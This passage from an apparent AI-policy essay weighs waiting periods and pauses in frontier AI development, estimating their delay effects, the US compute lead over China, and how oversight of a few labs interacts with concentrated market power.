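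The delay has so little effect partly because Anthropic's research continues. A lab can keep running experiments while it waits to begin a large training run, and most of a lab's development compute goes to work other than final runs. Anthropic's competitors also continue at full speed.

A waiting period before a lab can use a new model for AI research should slow progress more, because it interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. The AI Futures Project estimates that if labs kept this up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the first milestone by about two months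 and the second by three and a half to five months. All these delays are median estimates with wide ranges.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead. An agreement among three American labs is therefore enough for a short delay, but a long delay would need China to agree as well.

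### Whether the US can afford to slow down

Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down because its lead in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a similar figure of 1.8 if the two labs have equally good staff. A lab with that advantage could stop for three months and then make up the lost ground in a little over three more.

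The advantage extends to using AI. If the US has nine units of compute and China has one, and each puts half a unit into research, the US has 17 times as much left for running AI in its economy and military. Parrack adds that slowing down might make little difference to labs' speed anyway, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Slowing down would also give labs time to protect their models, whose theft could erase the lead overnight.

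He considers three objections. The first is that China could pool its chips while American labs keep theirs separate. If the two countries had held all 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, a nine-to-one American lead would have left China with 1.6 million, slightly fewer than OpenAI had. A pooled Chinese project could then roughly match the best-equipped American lab, though it would waste some capacity by combining different kinds of chips at many sites.

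Export controls could also fail during the slowdown. If China's total doubled while the American one stood still, the ratio would fall to 4.5.

The remaining objection is that the US could accidentally lose its lead. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models suggests a smaller lead. A 90-day wait would use up most of a four-month lead if Chinese labs didn't slow down too. The US would probably recover because of its compute advantage, but only if it noticed in time that it had fallen behind and hadn't lost anything it couldn't regain.

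### Easier oversight and concentrated power

A market with few leaders is easier to oversee. Placing evaluators inside five companies is practical, but placing them inside 50 would be much harder. Governments can also act quickly when they deal with only a few companies. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh.

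That episode also shows how much depends on a few companies and the officials who regulate them, since one order removed some of the best models in the world from everyone who used them. Parrack's argument about deployment applies to companies as well as countries. If two labs ran 80% of the world's AI compute, they would control most of the work that AI does. They could charge more for it, favour their own businesses and influence the governments that depend on them. An agreement among the leading labs to slow down could also protect their position, and Siegler notes that cynics see the recent pauses as an attempt to shut out competitors.

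The concentration comes mainly from the cost of compute, so oversight doesn't have to make it worse. Writing a safety plan or hosting evaluators adds little to a $50 billion compute bill, and a high threshold exempts smaller developers. An agreement that limited each lab's research compute would be riskier for competition. Limits proportional to the number of chips each lab has now would preserve today's ranking and stop a more efficient lab from expanding. An equal limit would avoid that, but the largest labs would have the most to lose by signing.

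A government can't control a capability for long by overseeing only the few leading companies that developed it. If open-weight models match the frontier in about four months and home computers can run similar models within a year, the government has that long to find a new danger and prepare for it. After that, an agreement with three or even seven companies won't cover everyone who has the capability.
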